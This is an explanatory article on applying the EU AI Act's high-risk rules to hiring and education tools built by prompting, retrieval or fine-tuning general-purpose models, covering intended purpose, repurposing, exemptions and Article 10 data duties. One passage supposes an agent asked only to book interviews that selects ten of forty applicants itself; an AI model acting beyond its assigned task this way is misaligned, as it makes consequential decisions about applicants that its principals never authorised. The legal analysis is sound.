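# Applying high-risk AI rules to general-purpose models adapted by prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning

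## What the rules require and how general-purpose models are adapted

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law is risk-based, so the duties on a system depend mainly on its purpose. For example, a firm that sells software for choosing employees has many duties, while one that sells a spam filter has almost none. Much of the Act's wording best fits a model that one firm trains for one task and then sells. Many products in hiring, lending and medicine are now made by taking a general-purpose model, which another company trained on broad data to do many tasks, and steering it with written instructions. The question is whether the Act's duties are still effective for such products.

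### Duties that follow the use

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under product law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in *Annex III*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online. The list has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Education covers admissions and marking students' work. Essential services include scoring people's creditworthiness, but not fraud detection. Employment includes software that filters job applications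 or evaluates candidates.

These entries describe uses without specifying a technique, so a decision tree that sorts applicants and a chatbot that sorts applicants fall under the same entry. The European Commission's guidance on hiring, *Employment*, lists as high-risk a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or historical hiring data and returns something like a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even if the recruiter can override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. Software that only arranges CVs in a searchable database, or only schedules interviews, is not high-risk.

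An organisation's duties depend on its role. The definitions here come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A downstream provider is one whose system incorporates an AI model. The model typically comes from another firm, but the definition also covers a company that builds on its own model.

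Articles 9 to 15 hold the technical requirements, and it is the provider who must see that the system meets them. In the amended text that the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, they come to this:

- *Article 9* requires a risk management system, in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.
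- *Article 10* requires data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, and it obliges the provider to examine them for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, a file that demonstrates compliance and whose contents *Annex IV* lists.
- *Article 12* requires the system to be capable of logging events automatically throughout its lifetime.
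- Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions and enough information to use the system properly.
- *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

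The Act requires a conformity assessment, which is a check against this list, before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider of a hiring tool does this check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessment body.

### The dates, and why they moved

No one has to comply with Articles 9 to 15 yet. They were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

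The legislators explained the delay in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law. The technical standards that would give providers practical ways to comply were late, as was other guidance. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment frameworks that the system needs. The legislators thought keeping the old date risked an unjustified rise in compliance costs. Because of the delay, there are no enforcement decisions under Articles 9 to 15, so arguments about how those articles fit prompted systems still rest on the text, guidance and technical evidence.

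The Act also exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before its date of application, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is sold. A vendor that first sells a CV ranker in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same design without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption makes it important to know what counts as a change of design when a product's behaviour depends on instructions that an employee can quickly rewrite.

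The Omnibus did more than move dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the enacting articles, shows several changes that bear on tools built from another firm's model:

- The firm that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs, and a breach can now bring a fine.
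- Smaller companies may fill in a simplified documentation form.
- The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory arm, takes over enforcement for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model.

A national authority would normally supervise an independent vendor of hiring software, but the AI Office would supervise a model maker that sold the same tool. The Omnibus adjusted Article 10's wording and the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but did not change Articles 9, 14 and 15.

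### Lighter duties for the makers of models

Companies that train general-purpose models have a separate set of duties, in a chapter that was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 53*). The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic ones. The company must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, for authorities that ask for it. It must also give information to firms that want to build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models.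 Makers of those models have extra duties.

Unlike the provider of a high-risk hiring system, a model maker does not have to show that its data represent job applicants or declare how accurately the model ranks them. This difference is justified because the maker cannot know every use to which thousands of customers will put the model, and it would make little sense to require testing for every use listed in Annex III when the model may never be put to most of them. The Act puts the burden on the firm that chooses the use, and then tries to supply that firm with what it needs. The maker must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations, but it may still protect its trade secrets. The written agreement is also meant to supply what these providers need, and the exemption from it for free and open-source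 components does not extend to general-purpose models.

### How builders train, prompt, feed and fine-tune

In ordinary supervised training, the builder starts from examples with known outcomes. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th job application, turned into numbers, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the employer invited that applicant to interview and 0 if it did not. The model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the values that make the average error over $n$ examples as small as possible:

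$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the recorded outcome. Training changes every parameter, and the $n$ examples are the model's only source of information about applicants. The builder holds all of the examples, so it can count how many came from women, look for wrong labels, remove examples and retrain.

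A general-purpose model also has parameters, usually many billions of them, but its maker has set them before the builder arrives. The maker first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge body of text, and then trains it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Given an input text $c$, the finished model produces an output $y$ one token at a time, with probability

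$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_{t} p_\theta\big(y_t \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

The methods of adaptation differ in which part of this expression the builder touches.

Prompting changes only $c$ and leaves the parameters as they were. The builder writes an instruction, such as "rank these candidates against the job description". In zero-shot prompting, the builder gives only the instruction. In few-shot prompting, the builder adds some worked examples, perhaps three CVs with the rankings an experienced recruiter gave them, and the model continues the pattern. The examples can change the output a good deal, but the model doesn't retain them, so the builder has to include them again in the next request. The builder has the instruction and the examples but will normally never see the training data, which the maker holds.

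Retrieval also changes $c$, but automatically for each request. The builder splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When a request arrives, software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt. The parameters again stay fixed. The builder or its customer holds the document store and can inspect it, correct it or delete from it at any time, so the text that informs an answer in March may be gone by April. Inspecting the store alone does not show how far the model relies on a passage rather than on what it learned in training.

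Fine-tuning changes $\theta$. The builder starts from the maker's parameters and continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often hundreds or thousands. It may adjust all the parameters or only a few. In low-rank adaptation, a popular way to train fewer parameters, the original ones stay fixed and the training fits a small correction that is added to them. For a square block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% of the nearly 17 million in the block. The builder holds the new examples, and the maker still holds the earlier training data. If the model is closed, the maker usually keeps the fine-tuned version too, and the builder reaches it over the internet. Downloading an open-weight model gives the builder the parameters but usually not the data used to train them.

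The Act defines training data as data used to fit parameters, and the obligations under Article 10 depend largely on that definition. Only training and fine-tuning fit parameters to data. Builders also combine the methods, and products commonly use a fine-tuned model with a long prompt and a document store.

### One hiring tool, built twice

If a software vendor sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employers are the deployers. The tool is high-risk no matter how the vendor builds it.

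Version A is a classifier trained from scratch on one employer's past hiring decisions. Suppose the employer has 20,000 old applications with a record of who got an interview. The vendor trains on 16,000 and keeps the other 4,000 for testing. The classifier gives each new application a score between 0 and 1, and the tool sorts applicants by score. If it gets 480 of the 4,000 test cases wrong, its error rate is 12%, plus or minus about one percentage point at 95% confidence. That number is easy to declare and check, but it measures agreement with the employer's past recruiters, so a classifier that reproduces their prejudices will have a low error rate.

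In Version B the vendor trains nothing. It writes a prompt template with an instruction, some criteria, and spaces for the job description and a batch of, say, 20 CVs. For each vacancy, its software fills in the template and sends it to a general-purpose model that another company trained and runs. The model returns a ranked list with a sentence or two of reasons for each candidate. The vendor is a downstream provider, and the model maker is a third party with only the lighter duties of Article 53 and whatever it has agreed with the vendor. If the vendor later adds the employer's competency guidelines as a document store, Version B uses retrieval. If it trains the model further on the employer's old decisions, Version B is fine-tuned and uses some of the same data as Version A.

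The two tools do the same job for a recruiter, but their outputs differ. Version A scores each applicant separately on one scale and gives the same application the same score every time. Version B ranks applicants relative to the others in their batch. With 200 applicants, it produces ten lists that share no common scale, and the vendor must find a way to merge them. Running it again on the same batch may produce a different order. Version B also gives reasons, which a recruiter may find more useful than a bare score, but these are also generated text and are not guaranteed to match what actually moved a candidate up or down.

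### Five assumptions behind the requirements

Articles 9 to 15 fit Version A well. They depend on five assumptions about how people build AI systems, all of which are more doubtful for Version B.

1. The purpose is fixed in advance. The provider judges risks, data and test thresholds against an intended purpose, so there has to be one, and it has to be narrow enough to judge against.
2. The builder controls the training data. Article 10 asks where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what is missing. The vendor of Version A can look this up in its own files.
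3. A test set yields a stable error rate. A provider that declares an accuracy level under Article 15 is promising that the figure from the test will roughly hold in use.
4. The builder can describe the design. The technical documentation presupposes an author who knows how the system works and why its developers made the choices they did, including the choices inside the model.
5. The assessed system stays the same. A conformity assessment covers the system as it stood on the day, plus any changes that the provider planned for in advance. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose is a substantial modification and calls for a new assessment. Version A changes when the vendor retrains it. Version B can change when the vendor edits a sentence, when the employer adds a document to the store, or when the model maker replaces the model.

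## Intended purpose when a model can serve almost any purpose

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and is also the standard for judging its risks, data and tests. Article 3(12) defines it as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. An inspector can therefore learn what a CV ranker is for by reading the vendor's manual and website, without watching a recruiter use it.

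Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a retailer might use a tool sold for ranking applicants for shop jobs to decide which existing staff to dismiss, a use the vendor didn't intend but could have foreseen. A listed use makes a system high-risk only if the provider intends it, so the maker of a spam filter does not acquire duties under Articles 9 to 15 if recruiters use the filter to sift applications. However, a provider whose system is already high-risk must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse in its risk management.

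### Why the Act sorts systems by purpose

The method rests on an argument that the Act never sets out in one place, but which runs roughly like this:

1. How much harm a system can do depends mainly on what people use it for.
2. The provider decides what the system is for, and states it before the sale.
3. Buyers mostly keep to the stated use.

A provider can therefore work out before the sale whether its system is high-risk, and an authority can check the answer. The provider needs to know by then because the conformity assessment must come before the sale. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and it must comply from the moment it goes on the market or into service.

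Version A, the classifier trained on one employer's past decisions, fits this argument easily. It can only turn an application into a score, so its vendor could hardly misdescribe it. Version B runs on a model that could also draft a lease or explain a tax form. The prompt template and the vendor's sales page make it a hiring tool, rather than anything in the model's parameters. The vendor wrote both and sells the result as a way to rank applicants, so the purpose is on record and classification works as well for Version B as for Version A.

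The versions differ only in how broadly the vendor can define the intended purpose. Version A was trained on one employer's vacancies, which limits what the vendor can plausibly claim for it. Version B returns a ranked list for any vacancy in almost any language, so the vendor could technically state its purpose as "ranking applicants for any job". The vendor would then have to show adequate accuracy and manage the risks across that whole range, so a prudent vendor will state a much narrower purpose than the tool seems able to serve.

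The argument assumes that the provider states the use, which is false for a general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant that a model maker sells directly to the public and to companies. The maker states either no particular use or every use, and the user picks one each time. Risk still depends on use, since the same assistant may write a birthday poem and then rank a job applicant last, but nobody knows at the time of sale which of these it will do. Buyers mostly keep to the stated use, but that doesn't limit what they do with the system if the maker has stated every use.

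### Systems sold for everything

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft covers systems that the provider presents as broadly applicable across contexts and functions. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

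A provider cannot rely on a sentence in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses if its examples, product positioning or general presentation promote them. It must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. For this purpose, those materials include contracts and usage policies as well as the documents listed in Article 3(12). If an assistant's terms prohibit employment decisions but its website carries a customer story about a recruiter who cut shortlisting from two days to an hour, the provider could not rely on the prohibition. It probably could if the website, help pages and contract all ruled out evaluating job applicants.

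Paragraph 12 of the draft moves a boundary that the Act draws fairly sharply. The Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose, but the draft counts the foreseeability of a use towards placing it within that purpose. One defence is that the trigger is still the provider's own presentation. A maker that advertises help with any task at work has stated a very wide purpose, which includes hiring. That seems a fair reading of Article 3(12), but it is more strained when a maker describes what its assistant can do without saying where people should use it.

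None of this is settled law. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). It planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will presumably start from them.

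If paragraph 12 is kept, an assistant that falls under it will need the full set of high-risk measures from 2 December 2027, for every listed use within its deemed purpose. Its maker would have to declare how accurately it ranks applicants, marks exams and scores borrowers. Few makers are likely to do this for a product that people mostly use to write emails. Writing consistent exclusions is far cheaper, and the paragraph does not require the maker to block anything. An assistant could therefore stay out of the high-risk class because of its written exclusions while still being able to rank CVs. The rule would have some value, because it would stop makers from advertising to recruiters while excluding recruitment in the small print, but it would do little to change what the assistant does when a recruiter pastes in twenty CVs.

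### The view that the user fixes the purpose

The alternative view is that a general assistant has no high-risk purpose until somebody gives it one, just as a spreadsheet is not a credit-scoring product until a bank builds a scorecard in it. The Act's rule on repurposing, Article 25(1)(c), gives this view some support. It expressly refers to general-purpose systems that are not classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. This view also places the duties on the party that knows the job, the applicants and the consequences of a bad ranking, none of which the maker of the assistant knows.

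The wording of Article 3(12) counts against this view, because it defines the purpose by what the provider intends and does not mention users. Adopting the view would also lose most of the benefit of classifying a product before it is sold, since an authority would have to find out how thousands of customers were using the same product. The duties would fall on firms that are often poorly equipped to carry them out. An employer with fifty staff knows what it wants from an assistant, but it cannot inspect the model or stop the maker from changing it.

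If an assistant's maker consistently excludes hiring, both views give the same result. The assistant is not high-risk as sold, and an employer that turns it into a tool for ranking applicants takes on a provider's duties. The views differ when an assistant is sold for every purpose. On the Commission's reading, its maker is the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that ranks applicants with it is only a deployer using it within its intended purpose. On the view that the user determines the purpose, all the duties under Articles 9 to 15 fall on the employer instead of the maker.

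Paragraph 12 thus has the odd side effect that an employer has fewer duties if it picks an assistant whose maker was careless about setting limits. However, that assistant would be on the market unlawfully unless its maker had carried out the conformity assessment.

### Becoming a provider by repurposing

Article 25(1)(c) moves responsibility when someone finds a high-risk use for an existing system. The system must already be on the market or in service, and must not be classified as high-risk. If a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party then changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that party becomes the provider and has to carry out the conformity assessment. (Article 25(1)(b) deals separately with substantial modifications of systems that are high-risk already.)

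The clearest example comes from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. In the example, a company licenses a general-purpose system, reaches it through an API (a connection that lets one program call another), and builds a recruiting tool that ranks batches of CVs in almost exactly the way Version B does. Schnurr concludes that the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. The company qualifies because it gave the general-purpose system a new purpose, even though it did not alter the system.

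The vendor of Version B has the same duties for a different reason. A model is not an AI system on its own, because nobody can use it without an interface and other components. A vendor that builds a ranking tool on a model has therefore developed a new system, rather than changed the purpose of an existing one, and is the provider under the ordinary definition.

The two routes may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a model maker's API often includes the maker's own filters and hidden instructions, which make it look much like a system. The distinction hardly matters for a dedicated tool such as a CV ranker, beyond some effect on the help the vendor can demand from its supplier. The vendor has stated the tool's purpose itself, so nobody has to ask whether the purpose changed. The distinction matters more where there is no dedicated tool. Under Article 25(1)(c), an authority then has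 to establish that someone changed the purpose, and the only evidence may be what employees typed into a chat window.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system can fall under a listed use and still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a system that its provider intends for any one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of human work that is already complete
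- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment.

The Commission reads the last of these narrowly, although it seems to suit prompted tools, many of which only summarise, extract or draft. The Commission accepts indexing, searching and translating files as preparatory, along with giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision. A system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is not preparatory. Adding a human reviewer does not change this, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. The provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by dividing the work into smaller tasks. If the vendor of Version B used one prompt to extract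 facts from each CV, another to compare them with the job description and a third to sort the results, the Commission would assess the three together as one system.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws any conclusion from it. Ranking job applicants by suitability is clearly profiling, so neither Version A nor Version B can use the exemption.

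Another of the Commission's examples shows that a small difference in what a prompted tool does can make it high-risk. A system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already defined is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post is high-risk. In conventional software, someone would have to build the second ability. A general-purpose model has both from the start, and which one it uses may depend on whether the recruiter has entered the qualifications.

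Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can fine a provider it finds misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This procedure depends on the provider knowing which task its system will perform, but the provider of a general assistant lacks that information when people use it in a listed area.

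### An assistant in the HR department

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they may use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

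The draft guidelines help somewhat in sorting the tasks. Sorting degrees into standard categories is descriptive, and the Commission accepts it as preparatory so long as it carries no evaluative weight. Comparing candidates with the selection criteria is high-risk, since the Commission places tools that assess this kind of fit within the listed use, and the comparison is also profiling. Summaries are harder to classify because anyone who reduces a six-page CV to five lines has to decide what matters in it, and the Commission does not regard labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task. A summary that leaves out a candidate's voluntary work may affect the shortlist even if it contains no evaluation. The recruiter can also move from an exempt task to a high-risk one in the same conversation by asking who fits best.

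The guidelines are much less helpful for deciding whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose. One recruiter's prompt is weak evidence of what the company intends. If the HR department circulated a standard prompt for comparing candidates, or trained recruiters to use one, the company would have specified a use in something very like instructions, and it would be hard to deny that the purpose had changed. The case is harder to judge when managers know what the recruiters are doing but nobody has written anything down. Schnurr asks the Commission to address this case, in which staff gradually come to use a system for a high-risk purpose without anyone having decided that they should. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

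He also warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. The CERRE series in which he writes had support or input from companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple and Microsoft, but the worry is reasonable. A firm of thirty people will not carry out a conformity assessment because its office manager once compared two CVs. But a high threshold would deny job applicants the protection of Articles 9 to 15, which they would have had if the firm had bought a product that made the same comparison. Setting the threshold at organised practice, such as a shared template or a written procedure, would probably fit the definition of intended purpose best, because that is where a company states a use, but it would also reward companies for not writing things down.

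### A lecturer drafting an exam

In Schnurr's university case, teaching staff use the assistant to draft assignments and exam exercises from existing course material. They also use it to generate sample solutions, then mark students' answers against these by hand. Schnurr again finds the classification uncertain, but here the Commission's examples fairly clearly support a lenient one.

Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and a tool that drafts exam questions doesn't evaluate anyone. The Commission exempts a tool that checks a finished exam for errors or ambiguous wording because it improves completed human work without altering the core content. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tool that writes the content. A closer match is a tool that generates questions to help an educator judge whether a student is ready for a certain level of study, which the Commission exempts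 as preparatory. Drafting exam questions looks like the same kind of task, with even less personal data involved.

The sample solutions are a slightly harder case, because students who answered correctly will lose marks if the assistant makes a mistake that the lecturer does not notice. The exemption probably still applies, since a sample solution contains no judgement of any particular student's work and producing it involves no profiling. It would no longer apply if the lecturer pasted in the students' answers and asked for marks, because the Commission treats systems that propose grades counting towards a final evaluation as high-risk. The assistant that wrote the questions would also propose grades if asked.

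### An agent that drifts into a listed use

Even the prompt may not reveal how an agent (a system that plans and uses other software to reach a goal) will be used. In Schnurr's hypothetical example, the provider of a general-purpose system adds these abilities, and a company connects the system to its own information systems. The agent may then take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose, although no one deployed it for that purpose.

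Suppose a manager asks an agent to book interviews for a vacancy, with forty applicants and ten free slots. The Commission lists scheduling interviews as an example of an exempt task, but this agent has to choose ten people first, so it opens the applications and picks the ten that seem strongest. It has then filtered job applications, which is a listed use, even though the manager only asked it to schedule interviews and the provider may never have mentioned recruitment.

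Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to such cases because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour and no one deliberately deployed it for that purpose. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system only if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. This rule would stop a provider from hiding a purpose among several components, but it would not create an intended purpose where there was none.

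Paragraph 12 would cover some of these agents. A provider that markets an agent for running any office process, without consistent limits, would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. If the provider has excluded hiring throughout its materials, what happened is best described as foreseeable misuse, which by definition can result from interaction with other systems as well as from human behaviour. But only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to manage foreseeable misuse, and this agent is not a high-risk system. One could argue that the manager changed the purpose by giving the agent access to the applications, though that stretches the idea of intention a long way. Unless that argument succeeds, no one has a provider's duties for the system that chose which ten of the forty applicants got interviews.

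## Data governance when the builder trains nothing

Once a provider has stated its system's purpose, Article 10 requires it to show that its data suit that purpose. This is hard to apply to Version B, because most of the article concerns training data and the vendor has trained nothing. Commentators have reached three conclusions: that the vendor is responsible for the model maker's training data, that Article 10 covers only the vendor's own test cases, or that each firm is responsible for the data it controls. No court has ruled on this, so the answer depends mostly on a few phrases in the Act.

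### What Article 10 requires of Version A

Article 10(2) lists what a provider's data practices must cover. For Version A, the data are the 20,000 old applications. The vendor must account for its design choices, such as using the text of a CV but not the photograph. It must know where the applications came from and, because they are personal data, why the employer first collected them, which was to fill vacancies, not to train software. It must account for cleaning and labelling, down to how it labels someone who withdrew before the interview. It must also assess whether it has enough suitable data. If only 300 of the applications were for engineering posts, the vendor probably can't claim to rank engineers.

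The vendor must also formulate its assumptions about what the data measure. This may be the most revealing duty for Version A, because the label records what a recruiter did and the vendor treats it as a sign of suitability.

The vendor must also examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those it finds. This duty applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Version A becomes such a case if the vendor retrains it on new decisions, because an applicant it ranks low gets no interview and then enters the next training set as a 0. Finally, the vendor must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. One possible gap is that nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

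Article 10(3) requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom employers will use the system. Several data sets can meet these requirements in combination, so the vendor could make up for a shortage of older applicants with a second employer's records. Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the setting of use as far as the purpose requires, so decisions from a warehouse in Rotterdam may be poor data for a tool sold to law firms in Madrid.

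*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns duties like these into checks for an assessor. The assessor confirms, for example, that a log records each transformation of the data, that someone tracks the versions of each data set, and that the provider has looked for groups missing from the data. These checks are feasible for Version A because its vendor has the files.

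### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus deleted Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and replaced it with a wider version in a new Article 4a. Sensitive data here means the special categories of EU data protection law, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The use must be strictly necessary, other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) must be inadequate for the purpose, and the firm must delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

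*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, criticised the old provision because developers could rely on it only once their systems had to comply. The European Union's legislators accepted the point, and according to a recital, providers can use Article 4a while they prepare for the high-risk requirements.

The condition that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data could be hard for the vendor of Version B to meet. The vendor of Version A can run its bias tests on its own computers, but the vendor of Version B has to send every test CV to the model maker. It could keep a separate list of applicants' ethnic origins and match it to the rankings afterwards, but a CV that mentions a disability or a job at a mosque would still disclose sensitive data. Article 4a leaves open whether a supplier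 that processes data only on the vendor's instructions counts as another party.

The Omnibus also replaced paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10, the two paragraphs at the centre of the dispute over prompted systems. It only updated their references to the provision that had moved and did not change the disputed wording.

### Sorting the data behind Version B

Article 3 of the Act defines four kinds of data, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy gives the definitions in full. Training data are used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its non-learnable parameters and its learning process, for example to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its examples instead of the general pattern. Testing data are used to evaluate the system independently, before it goes on the market or into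 service, to confirm that it performs as expected. Input data are the data a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output.

Version A's 16,000 applications are training data, and the 4,000 that the vendor set aside are testing data. Version B and its variants use a wider range of material:

| Material | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old decisions used for fine-tuning | Training data | They fit learnable parameters, even if the vendor trains only a small correction |
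| Worked examples in the prompt template | Input data, or none of the four | They change no parameters |
| Guidelines fetched from the document store | Input data | The system acquires them when a request arrives |
| Labelled cases used to choose a prompt | Arguably validation data | They help tune the system but don't train it |
| Fresh labelled cases kept for a final check | Testing data | They give an independent evaluation |
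| CVs from real applicants | Input data | The system bases its ranking on them |

The worked examples are hard to classify. The model receives them as input, but the definition refers to data provided to an AI *system*, and these examples are already part of the system that the vendor sells. They may be part of its design, like the wording of the instruction.

The classification matters because Article 10 sets no standard for input data. Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. An employer that fills the document store with its own guidelines therefore has this duty for those guidelines. If the vendor writes three worked examples into the template and ranks a man first in each, the examples may well affect the system's rankings. The quality standard in Article 10 doesn't cover them,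 however, because they are not training, validation or testing data. The vendor would still have to address the risk under Article 9.

One kind of prompt, the "soft prompt", does involve training. It is a set of numbers, rather than words, that software learns from examples and places in front of the user's text. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide to the law for software developers, counts it as a form of fine-tuning because it adds trainable parameters while leaving the original model unchanged. The examples behind a soft prompt are therefore training data, though the same examples would not be if the vendor used them to write an instruction in English.

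### Choosing a prompt on labelled cases

Suppose the vendor of Version B writes 20 prompts, runs each on the same 500 labelled applications and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels. The argument that these 500 cases are validation data goes as follows:

1. The model has already been through training, so the vendor is evaluating a trained system.
2. The wording of the prompt affects the rankings but is not something that training fits, so it is a non-learnable parameter.
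3. The vendor uses the 500 cases to tune that wording.

The second step is doubtful. Engineers normally use "non-learnable parameter" for numerical settings, such as how fast a model learns, and a paragraph of English is not obviously a parameter. But the vendor may well use the same cases to set the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Temperature is a non-learnable parameter under any interpretation of the term.

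Requiring data to serve every function in the definition seems too strict, because it would exclude cases that a developer used only to set the score at which a classifier recommends an interview. The argument would fail under that requirement, since the definition also mentions tuning the system's learning process and the vendor of Version B has no such process to tune.

The purpose of the definition supports the argument, since choosing among prompts carries the same risk of overfitting. If all 20 prompts had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score about 83% on the 500 cases by luck alone. The real effect would be smaller, because prompts for the same model tend to make some of the same mistakes. The 500 cases are probably best treated as validation data. Even if they are not, they cannot serve as testing data for the chosen prompt,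 because the evaluation would not be independent, so the vendor needs a second set.

However, calling these cases validation data does not necessarily bring them under Article 10's quality standard, because Article 10(1) depends on whether the system uses a training technique, not on whether the provider has validation data. If Article 10(6) governs Version B, the standard applies only to the second set, not to the cases the vendor used to choose which prompt to sell.

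### The argument for applying the whole article

The case for holding the vendor of Version B to every duty in Article 10 has five premises:

1. Article 10(1) covers high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data".
2. Version B runs on a model that its maker trained with data.
3. A system that runs on such a model makes use of such techniques.
4. The training, validation and testing data behind a system covered by Article 10(1) must meet the quality standard "whenever such data sets are used".
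5. The maker's training data are among the data sets used for Version B.

The main disagreement is over the third premise. Everyone accepts that the maker trained the model, but Article 10(6) limits the duties to testing data when a system is developed "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". Neither paragraph specifies who must do the training. If training by anyone counts, the premise holds and Article 10(6) does not apply. If only training by the provider during the system's development counts, Version B falls under Article 10(6), because its vendor only wrote a template and some software around it.

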